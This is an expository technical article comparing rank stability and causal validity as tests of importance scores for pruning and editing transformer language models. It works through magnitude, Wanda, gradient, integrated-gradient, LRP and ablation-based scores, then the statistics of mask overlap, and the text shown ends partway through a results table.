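# Rank stability and causal validity as tests of importance scores in model pruning and editing

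## What importance scores are for, and two ways to judge them

An importance score is a number that estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to what the network does. Engineers use these scores for pruning, which means removing low-scoring parts so that the network runs faster or uses less memory. Researchers also use them for editing, which means changing a few parts to alter the network's behaviour, for instance to make a chatbot refuse to help with crimes. Both groups rely on scores because they can't test every possible removal in a model with billions of weights.

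There are two common ways to judge whether a score deserves that role. One is to compute it again on different text and check whether the same parts rank highest. The other is to remove the parts and check whether the damage matches what the score predicted. The two checks can give conflicting results. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) reports that some of the most repeatable rankings are among the worst at identifying which parts can be removed safely.

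### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, an output layer converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

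Most of the weights in a block are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector $x$ and returns $y = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a grid of learned weights and $b$ is a vector of learned offsets. Each output $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$ depends on only one row of $W$, called a neuron row. Setting this row and its offset $b_i$ to zero makes $y_i$ zero for every input and leaves all the other weights unchanged.

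A block has an attention half, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) half, which processes each position separately. The attention half has several heads working side by side, each with its own slice of four linear layers (the query, key, value and output projections). In the models discussed here, the MLP has three linear layers (gate, up and down). LLaMA-3.1-8B, the open-weight model from Meta that Eswar and colleagues use as their main reference, therefore has seven linear layers in each of its 32 blocks, for a total of 224 layers and 1,376,256 neuron rows.

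Some models replace the single MLP with a mixture-of-experts layer, which has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The layer's output is the sum of the active experts' outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) audits three such models. One of them, OLMoE, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and each layer uses eight of its experts for each token.

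A component is anything on this list that can be removed or changed on its own, from a single weight to a whole layer. Large components contain smaller ones. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removes a head by zeroing its rows in the query projection and its columns in the output projection, and leaves the key and value projections unchanged because several heads share them. Eswar and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one row of one weight matrix, while Mishra uses it to mean a hidden unit of the MLP, which includes a gate row, an up row and a column of the down projection. A result about one kind of neuron may not hold for the other.

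### From a score to a mask

Pruning comes in two broad kinds. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, and it needs specialised software to save any time. Structured pruning removes whole heads, channels or layers, which ordinary hardware can skip directly. Both kinds now usually happen after training because, as *From Local to Global* (2025) explains, retraining a large model in full costs too much. Methods instead score the finished model using a small sample of text.

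That sample, called the calibration data, is often very small. Eswar and colleagues compute their scores on 128 passages of at most 128 tokens each from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. That is about 16,000 tokens for a model with over a million rows. Mishra uses 128 of the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems. A score computed on encyclopaedia articles reflects what the network does with encyclopaedia articles, so pruning by that score assumes that users' requests will use the network in a similar way.

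Pruning methods rely on scores because there are too many possible removals to test each one. For example, the number of ways to choose 30% of the rows in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model has roughly 365,000 digits. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual approach. Let $z$ be a list of zeros and ones, one per component, that represents a candidate removal, and let $L(z)$ be the model's average loss after that removal. Because $L(z)$ can be computed for only a few candidates, a pruning method builds a substitute that is faster to compute and looks for the candidate that minimises the substitute.

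The simplest search scores every component, sorts them by score, and takes the lowest 30%. The rule that ranks and picks components is the selector, and the set it picks is the mask. Eswar and colleagues sort all rows from all blocks in one global list. They exclude the embedding and output layers because each row there corresponds to a vocabulary entry, and zeroing it would destroy a word's identity rather than some shared computation. Sorting assumes that components matter independently, but they may not. For example, it may be safe to remove either of two rows but not both.

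Editing uses the same method with a different score. To make a model refuse harmful requests, Eswar and colleagues rank rows by how much more strongly they favour compliance on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, then zero the top-ranked rows. The masks are smaller, mostly covering 0.5% to 10% of the rows. The edited model loads and runs like the original, with no extra code steering it, so any change in behaviour must come from the zeroed rows.

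The usual measure of damage is perplexity. At each position in a test text the model gives the true next token some probability $p$, and the loss there is $-\log p$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. One that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a perplexity of 100,000, and a broken model can do even worse by giving high probability to wrong tokens. Eswar and colleagues measure a perplexity of 16.5 for the intact one-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 on WikiText-2.

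### Does the ranking repeat?

Rank stability is how closely a selector's ranking or mask repeats when something incidental changes. Researchers usually vary the calibration sample, but they can also change the random seed or the corpus. Eswar and colleagues compare scores from 8 passages with scores from 128. *CoCurve* (2026), which scores both single components and pairs, recomputes its estimates on random halves of the calibration set and correlates them.

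This check uses only the intact model, which largely explains its popularity. One computes the score twice and compares the two lists, without building a damaged model or defining and measuring a behaviour. In the Eswar study, calibration took less than 15 minutes of GPU time per model, while the full set of deletions, which covered hundreds of damaged models, took three to nine hours. A single deletion at a single rate takes only minutes, so computing time is a weaker reason to skip the deletion test when someone only needs to check one mask.

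There is also a decent argument for stability in its own right. If a mask changes a great deal from one sample to the next, much of it is due to chance in the sampling. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the calibration data into three or five parts and takes the median of the separate estimates, arguing that rankings are otherwise less stable and pruning decisions worse. *CausalGate* (2026) trains a set of gates to keep the ordering stable, because the raw effects of removing modules vary so much during training. *PALS* (2026) justifies a new score partly by expecting a statistic taken over about 262,000 tokens per layer to be stable, but acknowledges that no formal calibration experiment supports this.

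A selector that ranks rows by their position in the model file produces the same ranking on any text in any language, but that ranking contains no information about importance. A score computed from the weights alone is just as stable when the calibration data change, because it doesn't use them. Rank stability measures how much the ranking depends on the sample, but finding out how much the network depends on the rows requires intervening on the network.

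### Observation and intervention

Causal validity is how well a score predicts what happens to a stated behaviour under a stated intervention on the components. It relies on a distinction between observing and intervening that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to refusal. On the lowest rung, one observes the running model and tests whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict a refusal $y$, that is, whether $p(y\mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. On the next rung, one replaces those activations with another value $\tilde h$ and measures the resulting refusal rate, $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$.

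A positive answer to the question about prediction leaves the question about overwriting open. Perhaps an earlier layer encodes something that drives both the activations and the refusal by separate routes. The activations would then predict refusal very well, and overwriting them would change nothing. (The top rung concerns single cases: would this particular prompt have met with a refusal, had the activations been different? Someone choosing a mask for general use can mostly leave that aside.)

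The effect of removing an expert from a model depends on what the remaining experts supply in its absence. Usage counts don't measure this, though an expert that handles a large share of the tokens naturally looks important. Engmann and colleagues therefore ablate one expert at a single token, replacing its output with zero, and record the change in next-token loss, $\Delta L = L^{(-i)} - L$. They call a usage statistic causally valid at the token level if, among the experts active at a token, a higher value predicts a larger $\Delta L$.

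That definition is worth keeping narrow, because a score that passes for one behaviour (next-token loss), intervention (zeroing one expert) and scope (one token) could fail if any of these changes. This is true even of scores that come from an intervention. Mishra scores a head by replacing its output with its average over the calibration set and measuring how far the loss rises. The score is direct causal evidence about removing one head, but only a prediction about pruning, which removes dozens together. Other scores use gradients to estimate the effect of a change without making it, and they need the same test.

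### Three claims, and what each one needs

People may use the same ranking to claim that certain components are safe to remove, that changing certain components produces a behaviour, or that certain components are the mechanism of a behaviour. Sufficiency, specificity and necessity help to distinguish these claims.

Sufficiency means that changing the chosen set produces the effect. Necessity means that the effect cannot be produced without that set. Specificity means that changing a matched random set does not produce the effect. The random set is usually matched by layer. If the mask zeroes 500 rows in layer 12, the random mask also zeroes 500 rows in that layer, so any difference in effect must come from which rows were chosen. In ordinary speech, a "specific" edit is one without side effects, which is a different property and must be measured separately.

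A claim of safe removal requires sufficiency, meaning that the smaller model still works. The test has to remove the whole mask at once because, as explained above, rows can compensate for each other. Crediting the score for the result also requires specificity. If random masks of the same shape did equally well, the pruned model would still be usable, but there would be no reason to trust the score on the next model. Necessity is not required, because a mask can be safe to remove even if many others would have been just as safe.

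Claiming that changing some components produces a behaviour requires both sufficiency and specificity. An edit that makes a model refuse more is poor evidence for the selector if zeroing any 2% of the rows at the same depths has the same effect. Eswar and colleagues hold that pruning and safety editing require only these two properties, and they explicitly make no claim of necessity.

Calling components the mechanism also requires showing that they are necessary, which redundancy makes difficult. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with a toy circuit in which component C works if either A or B works. Knocking out A or B alone has no effect, so neither is necessary. Yet if both are broken, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so each is sufficient. If C instead needs both A and B, each is necessary and neither is sufficient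 alone. Backup heads in real networks, which take over when the usual head fails, resemble the first case. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states mathematically that the effect of restoring a component and the effect of deleting it are different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

So a component that the model uses can look dispensable. A component that the model doesn't normally use can also look important. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which an edit changes the model's answer through a route that was unused until the edit opened it. The edit's success is therefore not evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer. A claim about mechanism requires assumptions beyond the component being necessary. For activation patching (copying activations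 from one run of a model into another), *Position* (2026) states these assumptions as that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the intervention has not activated a dormant one.

Studies use "sufficient" in different senses, which can mislead readers who compare them. In research on circuits, small subnetworks thought to carry out a task, it often means that a set of components can perform the task alone. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) tests this by keeping the chosen heads and ablating all the others. Eswar and colleagues do nearly the reverse, changing the chosen rows and keeping everything else, so a set can easily pass one test and fail the other.

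### The choice in one concrete case

Suppose an engineer has to remove 30% of the neuron rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B, about 413,000 rows, without retraining afterwards. She has two selectors. One gives almost the same mask whether she calibrates it on 8 passages or 128. The other gives masks that overlap much less, so tens of thousands of rows move in or out of the mask depending on the sample.

She has learned only which rows each selector would pick if she ran it again. With no other evidence, choosing the repeatable selector is reasonable, and most people would do it. But she needs to know which mask leaves a model that still predicts text, and whether either mask beats 413,000 rows drawn at random from the same layers. To find out, she has to zero the rows and measure how well the model predicts text.

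## What the common scores measure

The engineer wants to know how much the loss rises when a row goes. For one row $i$, with the rest of the model left alone, the answer is

$$\Delta_i = L_{-i} - L,$$

where $L$ is the intact model's average loss on some text and $L_{-i}$ is the loss with row $i$ at zero. Measuring this takes a separate run of the model for every row. At one second a run, the 1,376,256 rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B would take 16 days. The common importance scores are cheaper substitutes for $\Delta_i$. Each would put the rows in the right order if some assumption about the network held, and some of these assumptions are much easier to believe than others.

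### Scores from weights and activations

The simplest score is the size of the weights. For one weight it is $|W_{ij}|$, and Eswar and colleagues average it over the row, $s_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j |W_{ij}|$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Computing it requires no text and no run of the model. It would order the rows correctly if all the inputs to a layer were about the same size and all its outputs mattered equally to later layers. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) traces doubts about magnitude back to 1988. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a few hidden features in these models have values about 100 times larger than the rest, so the condition on inputs fails. If a row has weights of 0.1 and 0.5 on inputs of 100 and 1, the smaller weight contributes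 10 to the output and the larger one 0.5, but pruning by magnitude removes the smaller one.

Their own score, Wanda, multiplies each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over all calibration tokens. Computing it takes one forward pass over the calibration data, for which Sun and colleagues use 128 sequences from C4, a large corpus of web text. Removing $W_{ij}$ changes output $y_i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, and $S_{ij}$ is the square root of the summed squares of those changes. The score doesn't measure how much a change in $y_i$ matters to the model. Wanda avoids having to estimate this by comparing each weight only with others in the same row, which all feed the same output, and by removing the same share of every row.

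Eswar and colleagues need one number per row, so they sum the products: $s_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$, where RMS is the root mean square over the calibration data. Wanda compares weights only within a row, so it can ignore how much each row's output matters to later layers. The summed score compares different rows, so it needs that information but doesn't include it. The sum also ignores signs. For example, if a row has weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs that are always equal, its output is always zero (apart from any offset) and removing it changes nothing, yet its score can be large. In general, the sum is only an upper bound on the typical size of the row's output. A bad result for the row-summed score is therefore weak evidence against Wanda as its inventors use it.

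In *D2Prune*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues object that Wanda reflects the size of outputs rather than the error from pruning. The two are the same for a single weight but differ when many weights are removed at once and their effects add or cancel. The paper's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that scores of this kind rely on a layer's inputs looking the same in use as they did in calibration. In LLaMA-2-7B, the sizes of the activations shifted markedly between C4 and the tasks used to test pruned models.

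Mean absolute activation is the average absolute value of a row's output over calibration tokens, $s_i = \mathbb{E}\,|y_i|$, and doesn't use the weights directly. It also takes one forward pass. Because it uses the real output, it handles the cancelling row correctly. It can still differ from the effect of removing a row, because later layers don't respond to every output in proportion to its size. In LLaMA's MLP, a gate row's output $u$ passes through the function $u/(1+e^{-u})$ before it multiplies the output of the matching up row. A gate row that consistently outputs −10 has a large mean absolute activation, but removing it changes almost nothing, because the function maps −10 to about −0.0005 and the 0 left after deletion to 0.

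### The first-order estimate

Scores based on weights and activations stop at the layer's own output, whereas a gradient covers everything between the row and the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $w$, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, Taylor's expansion gives

$$L(w+\delta) = L(w) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

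Zeroing row $i$ is the change that equals $-W_{ij}$ on that row's weights and zero everywhere else. Substituting it (and leaving out the offset) gives

$$\Delta_i \approx -\sum_j g_{ij}W_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} W_{ij}\,H_{ij,ik}\,W_{ik}.$$

The first sum is the first-order estimate, gradient times change. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) calls this expansion the most common way to measure a change in loss. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimate for every row. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores all of LLaMA-3.1-8B this way in about two seconds, although it differentiates the model's output rather than its loss.

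Some methods use only the size of the gradient, $\lVert g_i\rVert$. This measures how the loss responds to a small change of fixed size, but removing a row changes each of its weights by the weight's full value. The two would agree only if removal were a small change of about the same size for every row. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (2026) reports cases in which removing components with large gradients improved a network's generalisation.

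Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, so in a well-trained network the first-order estimate of the effect of removing any part is close to zero. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) drops the first-order term for roughly this reason and estimates the second-order one from gradients. Molchanov and colleagues found that the textbook version for a group of weights, $\left(\sum_j g_{ij}W_{ij}\right)^2$, tracked the measured effect very poorly when the group was large. They generally prefer $\sum_j (g_{ij}W_{ij})^2$, in which the terms cannot cancel. They also show that, under their assumptions, squaring before averaging over examples yields the variance of the gradient, a standard substitute for curvature. So a score that practitioners call first-order may work largely because it contains second-order information.

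Squaring also removes the sign of the change in loss. A unit whose removal would lower the loss therefore gets the same score as one whose removal would raise it by the same amount, and is just as likely to be kept.

### Where the estimate breaks down

A factor $z_i$ scales each row's output and equals 1 in the intact model and 0 after the row is removed. The first-order estimate uses the slope of the loss at $z_i=1$ to extrapolate linearly to $z_i=0$.

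Removal is a large change, and the loss may curve between $z=1$ and $z=0$. If the loss contains a term $c(1-z)^2$, that term's slope at $z=1$ is zero, so its first-order estimate is also zero, but removal raises the loss by $c$. Adding the second-order term makes the estimate exactly $c$.

A gradient-based estimate can miss a row's importance when the row's effect has levelled off, which is called saturation. Suppose the model's score for the right answer depends on the row as $\tanh(5z)$, a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens just below 1. At $z=1$ the slope is about 0.0009, so the estimated drop from removing the row is also about 0.0009. The real drop is almost 1. The curvature at $z=1$ is small too, so adding a second-order term does not fix the estimate.

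Interactions between rows are a worse problem for pruning, because they cause errors even when each row is measured perfectly. If two rows can each compensate for the other's removal, the loss contains a term like $c(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$, which stays at zero until both are removed. Any method that adds up separate scores will therefore predict that removing both leaves the loss unchanged. *OrthoReg* (2020) makes this objection to pruning methods for image networks, arguing that they assume filters (the units such networks apply across an image) are independent, although the features within a layer are highly correlated.

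The cross terms of the Hessian would reveal the backup pair, but a Hessian with one variable per row of LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.9 trillion entries. Second-order methods for language models therefore work on one layer at a time and try to preserve that layer's output. The best-known, SparseGPT, scores a weight by $W_{ij}^2/(H^{-1})_{jj}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the layer's own error. The computation required grows with the cube of the layer's width. Sun and colleagues show that without the cross terms and a small stabilising constant, this score is the square of Wanda's.

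Evidence also supports the first-order estimate. On standard image classifiers, Molchanov and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.93 between their scores and the measured effect of removing single units. In one small layer, they found that re-measuring after each removal did about as well as trying every combination, as long as few units were removed. But they usually remove around 2% of the filters at a time, fine-tune, and score again, because the contributions change as pruning proceeds. Removing 30% of the rows based on a single ranking, with no fine-tuning, relies on the estimate far outside the conditions in which this evidence was gathered.

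### Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and their average

Integrated gradients (IG) addresses saturation by averaging the slope along the whole route instead of reading it at one end. For a quantity $a_i$ that moves from a baseline of zero to its real value,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the $\tanh$ example this gives almost exactly 1, and 16 evenly spaced midpoints are enough to recover it. If only row $i$ moved along the path, IG would equal the effect of removing the row, apart from the sign. But that would need a separate path for each row, which takes more compute than deleting the rows one by one. Eswar and colleagues use 16 steps, about 16 backward passes, to score all rows, so the rows have to share a path. The attributions then add up to the total change along the path, but a row's attribution need not equal the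 effect of removing that row alone. This is sometimes an advantage. For the backup pair, a shared path gives each row $c/2$ (again ignoring the sign), whereas removing the rows one at a time gives both zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up a total. It starts with an amount of relevance at the model's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. In its simplest form, input $j$ of a linear layer receives

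$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{W_{ij}x_j}{\sum_k W_{ik}x_k}\,R_i.$$

LRP divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so if two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to an output with relevance 6, they receive 4 and 2. A row's score is the relevance that reaches its output. When contributions nearly cancel, their sum approaches zero and dividing by it makes the shares very large, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. Eswar and colleagues use AttnLRP, a variant with rules for attention, and start from the next-token loss. Computing the scores takes about one backward pass. Removing a unit from a purely linear network changes the output by the unit's share, but in a transformer the rules guarantee only that the shares add up to the total. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi,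 Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use LRP to find and remove parts of language models that they judge irrelevant to inference.

Eswar and colleagues also combine the two. They rank all $N$ rows by LRP and again by IG, with rank 1 the most important, and average:

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{rank}_{\mathrm{LRP}}(i)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{rank}_{\mathrm{IG}}(i)}{N}\right)$$

Consensus-2 averages each row's ranks under layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG). Ranking puts the two methods on one scale but discards the size of the gaps between scores. Averaging helps if LRP and IG make errors on different rows, which is the paper's reason for using the average. Anyone reimplementing the score should check its direction. The paper's appendix describes masking the rows with the lowest combined rank, but under its own convention those are the most important rows.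 Safe pruning requires masking the rows with the highest combined rank.

### One ranking or many

After scoring each row, the engineer must decide whether to rank rows across the whole model or within each layer. A global ranking, such as the one Eswar and colleagues use, may remove half the rows from some layers and hardly any from others. Ranking within each layer removes the same share from every layer, on the assumption that all layers can spare it.

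A global ranking needs scores that are comparable across layers, and many aren't. If you multiply one row of the up projection in a LLaMA MLP by ten and divide the down-projection weights that multiply its output by ten, the model computes exactly what it did before, and the effect of removing the row is unchanged. But the row's magnitude, row-summed Wanda score and mean activation all grow tenfold, and its gradient shrinks tenfold. Gradient times weight, IG, LRP and direct measurement stay the same. Training doesn't prevent two layers from differing by a factor like this, so a global ranking by magnitude may mostly sort layers by their scale, and it can remove every row of a layer whose weights happen to be small.

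This may explain why the published results seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within a row worked better than comparing them across a layer in language models, for both magnitude and Wanda scores, but not in image classifiers. Ai and colleagues, who score by gradient times weight, found the reverse for whole heads and MLP units. With half of LLaMA-3.1-8B removed, a global ranking gave a perplexity of 48.94 on WikiText and a local one gave 90.01. However, they also had to keep at least one unit in every layer and set separate pruning rates for attention and MLP by hand. Without the separate rates, perplexity rose to 102. One likely reason they needed separate rates is that they sum over all the weights in a unit, and a head in this model has about a million weights in its query and output projections alone, while an MLP unit has about 12,000.

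### Building the intervention into the score

Direct ablation measures $\Delta_i$ itself, and it is practical when the components are large because there are fewer of them to test. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, has only 1,024 attention heads. Pruning by these measurements still assumes that removing several components together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. Two methods from 2026 start from these measurements.

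Causal Attribution Pruning, the method of *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, masks one head at a time and records the rise in loss on 384 to 768 problems. These come from GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). It then rescales the results to a factor between 1 and 10 and multiplies every weight in the head by it:

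$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot I(h),\qquad I(h) = 1 + 9\,\frac{\Delta_h-\Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max}-\Delta_{\min}}$$

A global threshold on $S_{ij}$ determines which weights are pruned. Weights within a head are therefore still ranked by magnitude, and the intervention only sets how strongly each head is protected from pruning. MLP weights make up about four-fifths of the block weights in Llama-3-8B, but no experiment tested them, and they take the average factor of the heads in their layer.

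The main comparison is with Wanda. With 20% of the weights removed from Llama-3-8B, Causal Attribution Pruning scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge and Wanda scored 43.9%, a relative gain of 61% that the paper presents as its headline result. On GSM8K at the same level, Causal Attribution Pruning scored lower than Wanda, 65.4% to 72.1%. With 50% removed, its perplexity on Llama-3 reached 428, against 56 for Wanda, which the paper attributes to the untested MLP weights. On Mistral-7B, the two methods were within two points of each other at 10% and 20% removal, and Causal Attribution Pruning did better on all three benchmarks at 50%.

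Some of these accuracies improve with heavier pruning, which makes them hard to trust. On Llama-3, Wanda's GSM8K score rises from 59.5% to 72.1% as pruning increases from 10% to 20%. On Mistral, both methods score higher on ARC-Challenge with 50% of the weights removed than with 10%. The prompts require a strict answer format, so part of the change may be in formatting rather than reasoning. The methods also differ in more than masking, since Wanda ranks weights within rows and the new method ranks them globally. A run with shuffled head factors, or with plain global magnitude, would show how much the masking contributed, but the paper includes neither. It doesn't report total running time either, but masking 1,024 heads on 384 problems takes about 393,000 single-problem forward passes, while Wanda needs 384.

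*CausalGate* works with whole attention and MLP modules, of which TinyLlama-1.1B has 44. It zeroes each module's output and measures how far the model's next-token distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\Delta_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,\, m_i\to 0)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)$$

This measurement counts any change in the prediction, including improvements. The method then trains one number per module, called a gate, to reproduce a running average of these measurements and their order, and removes the modules with the lowest gates.

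Removing 10% of the modules raised perplexity on WikiText from 13.58 to 18.46. At the same level, GateSkip, another method with trained gates, reached 22.43, and choosing modules by the size of their activations gave 81.11. The last comparison is fairly clear evidence for intervention over observation, although the gates also train on the language-modelling loss, so the ablation measurements may not explain the whole difference. At 5% removal, GateSkip did better (14.71 against 16.00). The model ran only modestly faster, by 1.08 times at 10% removal and 1.20 times at 20%, where perplexity reached 67. Training repeats all 44 ablations at every step for up to 1,000 steps, or about 45,000 forward passes including the intact runs.

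In a test reported in the appendix, switching off the loss term that preserves the order lowered the gates' rank correlation with the measured effects from 0.68 to 0.43, but perplexity at 10% removal only rose from 18.46 to 19.2. Removing 10% of the 44 modules means removing four, so the order of the other forty does not affect the result.

In the table, a pass is one run over the whole calibration set unless the entry says otherwise.

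| Score | What it observes | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Size of the weights | Inputs; all later layers | No data, no passes |
| Wanda, single weights | Change in the layer's output when one weight goes | Later layers; joint effects | 1 forward pass |
| Wanda, summed over rows | Upper bound on the size of a row's output | Signs; later layers | 1 forward pass |
| Mean absolute activation | Size of a row's output | How later layers use it | 1 forward pass |
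| Gradient norm | Response of the loss to a tiny nudge | Size of the actual change | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| First-order estimate | Slope of the loss times the change | Curvature, saturation, interactions | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope along a path from zero | Effect of removing one row alone | About 16 backward passes |
| LRP | A row's share of the relevance passed back from the output | Any guarantee that the share equals the effect of removal | About 1 backward pass |
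| Consensus-2 | Average of the LRP and IG ranks | Sizes of the gaps; errors that both share | LRP and IG together |
| Direct ablation | Measured effect of removing one component | Joint effects | 1 forward pass per component |
| Causal Attribution Pruning | Measured effect of each head, times weight magnitude | Effects of MLP parts; differences within a head beyond magnitude | 1,024 forward passes for Llama-3-8B |
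| CausalGate | Measured shift in predictions for each module | Joint effects; whether the shift helps or harms | About 45,000 forward passes on single batches for TinyLlama, plus gate training |

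## Measuring rank stability, and why a stable ranking can be wrong

Every importance score depends on an assumption that may fail in a particular network. Rescoring the parts on different text is a good way to measure how noisy a score is, but it can't detect a score that measures the wrong thing, because the same error occurs both times.

### How to compare two rankings

The engineer starts with two samples of text that share no passages. She scores every row on each sample and compares the results, then repeats this with several pairs of samples to see how much the comparison varies. To measure the effect of the random seed, she keeps the text fixed and changes only the seed. To measure the effect of the corpus, she might take one sample from Wikipedia and the other from web pages. Each test covers only the source of variation she changed. For example, the nine runs in *PALS* all used the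 same calibration set and differed only in the seed for breaking ties, so their spread leaves out calibration noise, as the paper acknowledges.

She should resample whole passages rather than single tokens, because tokens in the same passage depend strongly on each other. *CoCurve* splits its calibration set by sequence for this reason. *PALS* uses 262,000 tokens per layer, but they come from only 128 sequences, so they provide fewer than 262,000 independent observations.

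Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole. If $d_i$ is the difference between row $i$'s two ranks and there are $N$ rows with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Pruning depends on which rows fall below the cut-off, so the engineer also needs to compare the masks. The Jaccard overlap of masks $A$ and $B$ is the number of rows in both divided by the number in either:

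$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Jaccard overlap is lower than the share of each mask's rows that also appear in the other mask. Two masks of equal size with overlap $J$ share $2J/(1+J)$ of their rows, so an overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each mask is the same. Eswar and colleagues describe an overlap of 3–6% as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100 top-ranked ones. That is correct for the distinct rows of both masks combined, but each mask shares about 6 to 11 of every 100 of its own rows with the other.

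Two random masks also overlap. If each contains a share $k$ of the rows, a row is in both with probability $k^2$ and in at least one with probability $2k-k^2$, so the expected overlap is about

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k^2}{2k-k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}.$$

Chance overlap is 0.18 for 30% masks and 0.005 for 1% masks. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore close to chance for 30% masks but forty times chance for 1% masks. Chance overlap reaches 0.33 for 50% masks, which is one reason reported overlaps often rise with the pruning rate.

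Both measures can also be misleadingly high when the ranking pools all layers. Suppose a model has 32 blocks of equal size. On every sample, each row in a block scores higher than every row in the block before it, but the order inside each block is random. Two samples would then give a Spearman correlation of about 0.999 and a Jaccard overlap of about 0.95 at 30%, even though the scores contain no reproducible information about which rows to prune within a block. Comparing rankings within each layer and then averaging the results avoids this problem. Eswar and colleagues compare all rows at once, so their figures may partly reflect stable differences between layers.

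### Samples that overlap

Eswar and colleagues compare scores from 8, 16, 32 and 64 passages with scores from 128. Each smaller sample is part of every larger one, so some of the agreement comes from using the same text twice. The 64-passage sample, for example, makes up half of the 128-passage reference.

Overlapping samples produce correlated scores even when the scores are pure noise. Suppose a score gives each row a new random number for every passage and averages them. Two separate samples would give unrelated rankings, but the average over $n$ passages has a correlation of $\sqrt{n/N}$ with the average over $N$ passages that include them. This is 0.71 for 64 passages out of 128 and 0.25 for 8 out of 128. The comparison of 8 with 128 is the most informative of the four because the 8 passages make up only a sixteenth of the reference.

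*RACE* (2026) also uses nested samples. It selects neurons in Qwen3-4B using up to 378 programming problems, and takes the selection from all 378 as its reference. With 100 problems, the top 1% of neurons have an overlap with the reference of 0.82 in the MLP and 0.93 in attention. With 200 or more, every overlap it reports exceeds 0.89 in the MLP and 0.94 in attention. But 200 problems are more than half of those used for the reference, so selections from two separate sets of 200 would probably overlap less.

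*CoCurve* has the cleaner design because it compares estimates from random halves that share no sequences. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, its estimates for single components have a Pearson correlation between halves of 0.994 to 1.000, which measures agreement in values rather than ranks. The estimates for pairs of components correlate at 0.885 to 0.996. Interactions between components, which single-component scores ignore, are thus noisier to estimate but still fairly repeatable in these models.

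### The stability figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B

The table gives the main results from Eswar and colleagues for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The first three columns of numbers compare 8 passages of WikiText-2 with 128, and the last two compare 128 passages of WikiText-2 with 128 from C4. The number of rows replaced follows from the Jaccard overlap and the mask size, about 413,000 rows.

| Score | Spearman, 8 v. 128 | Jaccard at 30% | Rows replaced | Spearman, WikiText v. C4 | Jaccard at 30% |
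|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed over rows | .9998 | .981 | 4,000 | .9998 | .993 |
| Mean absolute activation | .994 | .934 | 14,000 | .993 | .942 |
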